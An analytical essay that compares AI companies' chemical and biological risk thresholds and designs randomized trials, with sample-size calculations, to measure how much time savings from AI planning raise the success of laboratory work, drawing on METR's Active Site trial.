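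| Company | What the chemical and biological thresholds measure | Baseline | Where speed counts explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic training; replacing scarce experts for well-resourced teams | AI models and tools of 2023 | Research by large, top-tier teams, including weapons development in principle |
| OpenAI | Enabling novices to create known threats; enabling experts to create novel ones, or full automation | Tools of 2021 | AI self-improvement; nuclear threats, as a research category |
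| Google | Added expected harm from actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | AI research |

### Should speed alone count?

One reason to count speed is that time and money help people overcome physical obstacles. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, but not an absolute one. A threshold based only on ability does not distinguish an attacker with 300 laboratory hours from the same attacker with 360. If AI made every actor 4% more likely to succeed, the expected number of successful attacks would also rise by 4%, even if nobody gained a new ability.

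But nearly every useful tool saves time. Search engines and online journals made planning faster, and a company can't use a threshold they would have crossed to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards triggered by speed alone would also block a lot of help for legitimate biologists, who want to save time too.

An effect of 3% to 5% is too small to justify its own threshold, but it still belongs in an overall estimate of risk. Anthropic's policy requires a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and this report could include a figure for r, a range for m and the resulting change in the chance of success. If a trial showed the true effect was near the top of the earlier ranges, which reach 50% for a small group, the case for a threshold would be much stronger.

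### A trial with one budget

A trial could measure the effect by giving each participant a fixed budget, for example 300 hours and $3,000, to complete a harmless laboratory task, and letting them decide how to divide both the time and the money between planning and bench work. Researchers would randomly assign a third of participants to work without AI, a third to use AI only for planning, and a third to use it throughout.

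| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| AI for planning only, against no AI | The reallocation effect, plus any benefit from a better plan |
| AI throughout, against AI for planning only | The direct effect of AI at the bench |
| AI throughout, against no AI | The total effect, as in the Active Site trial |

The first comparison still mixes two effects, because AI may produce a better plan as well as a quicker one. To separate them, the researchers could add a group that plans without AI, then swaps its plans for AI-assisted ones and continues with the hours it has left. If this group does better than the no-AI group, the difference comes from better plans. Any further advantage for the planning-only group comes mainly from extra time, though people may also work better from a plan they wrote themselves.

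A study that limits AI help to planning needs a strict rule for when people can use the AI, because they return to planning when an experiment fails. If they can then ask the AI what went wrong, they are getting help with the bench work. The simplest rule is to end AI access when bench work begins. The study would then somewhat underestimate the time AI saves, because people would have to do any later planning without it.

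Participants must also be free to use the saved time elsewhere, unlike in the Active Site trial. The researchers could pay them a flat fee plus a bonus for success, let them go home whenever they liked, and let them keep half of any unspent money.

Each participant would keep a time diary with separate entries for reading, designing, ordering, checking the AI's answers, bench work and waiting. The researchers would check the diaries against door records and AI logs, because people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. Participants would buy everything through one account, at market prices and with ordinary delivery times, so that a wrong order would waste as much money and time as it would outside the trial.

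Suppose the no-AI group averages 100 hours of planning and 200 hours of laboratory work, while the planning-only group averages 50 and 225 and leaves 25 hours unused. The planning share s is 100/300, or one third. AI saved half of the planning time, so r is 0.5, and half of the saved time went to laboratory work, so m is also 0.5. The laboratory multiplier g is 225/200, or 1.125. If AI saved only a few hours, the estimate of m would be unreliable because it would be one small difference divided by another.

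Researchers could get a first estimate of m more cheaply without a laboratory, for example by having volunteers make telescope mirrors. But the volunteers would not fear arrest, so m could be quite different for an attacker.

### How many people it would take

The obvious thing to measure is how many people succeed, but that would take an enormous trial. If failure is bad luck, a g of 1.125 would raise the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's internet-only group to about 7.4%, a relative increase of 12%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

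n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 reflects the usual standards, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The result is about 16,000 people per group, or nearly 50,000 for the three main groups.

| Relative rise from 6.6% | People per group |
|---|---|
| 3% (the working value for a novice) | about 250,000 |
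| 12% | about 16,000 |
| 20% | about 6,000 |
| 100% | about 320 |

METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, most of which wouldn't grow with the number of participants. But paying nearly 50,000 people $20 an hour for 300 hours would by itself cost almost $300 million.

A trial of an easier task would need fewer people, but still too many. For cell culture, the same g would raise the internet-only group's success rate from 55% to about 60%, and the trial would need about 2,100 people per group. An easy task is also a poor substitute for a stage at which most people fail.

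A study would need far fewer people if it measured laboratory hours instead of success rates. Comparing average hours between two groups takes about 15.7 × (σ/d)² people per group, where σ is the standard deviation (how widely people's hours vary) and d is the difference to detect. If σ is 75 hours and AI adds 25, the study needs about 140 people per group. Detecting the same increase in laboratory time through success rates would take 16,000 per group.

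The trial should also record how many steps of the task each person completes, which would show whether the extra hours led to more progress. If the task has 22 steps, as in the Active Site trial, and the standard deviation is five steps, a trial with 140 people per group could detect a difference of about 1.7 steps.

### What an extra hour is worth

The trial would measure how many more hours participants spend on laboratory work, but not how much those hours raise their chance of success. Comparing participants who chose to work longer with those who didn't would be misleading, because those who work longer may be more motivated, and those who succeed quickly may stop early.

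A second experiment should therefore assign the hours at random. Nobody would use AI, everyone would get the same workable plan, and each person would get either 150 or 300 hours at the bench. If 6.6% succeed with 150 hours, and a second 150 hours gives those who failed the same chance again, about 12.8% should succeed with 300. Detecting a difference that large would take only about 360 people per group. A middle group with 225 hours would give some idea of whether later hours add more or less to the chance of success than earlier ones.

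If the gain were steady, each extra hour would add about 0.04 percentage points to the chance of success for people with a workable plan, and 25 hours would add about one point. If only half of a group had such a plan, as among the AI users attempting cloning in the Active Site trial, the average gain would be about half a point, unless the extra time helped the others correct their plans.

Splitting the work into two experiments would also let researchers repeat only the smaller trial as AI models improve. METR notes that four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, so results about any one model soon become dated. The experiment on hours uses no AI, so its results would stay useful for much longer and researchers could run it just once. METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, and says adding another model is straightforward once researchers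 have recruited the participants. It sees finding skilled people to run such trials as a bigger obstacle than the cost.
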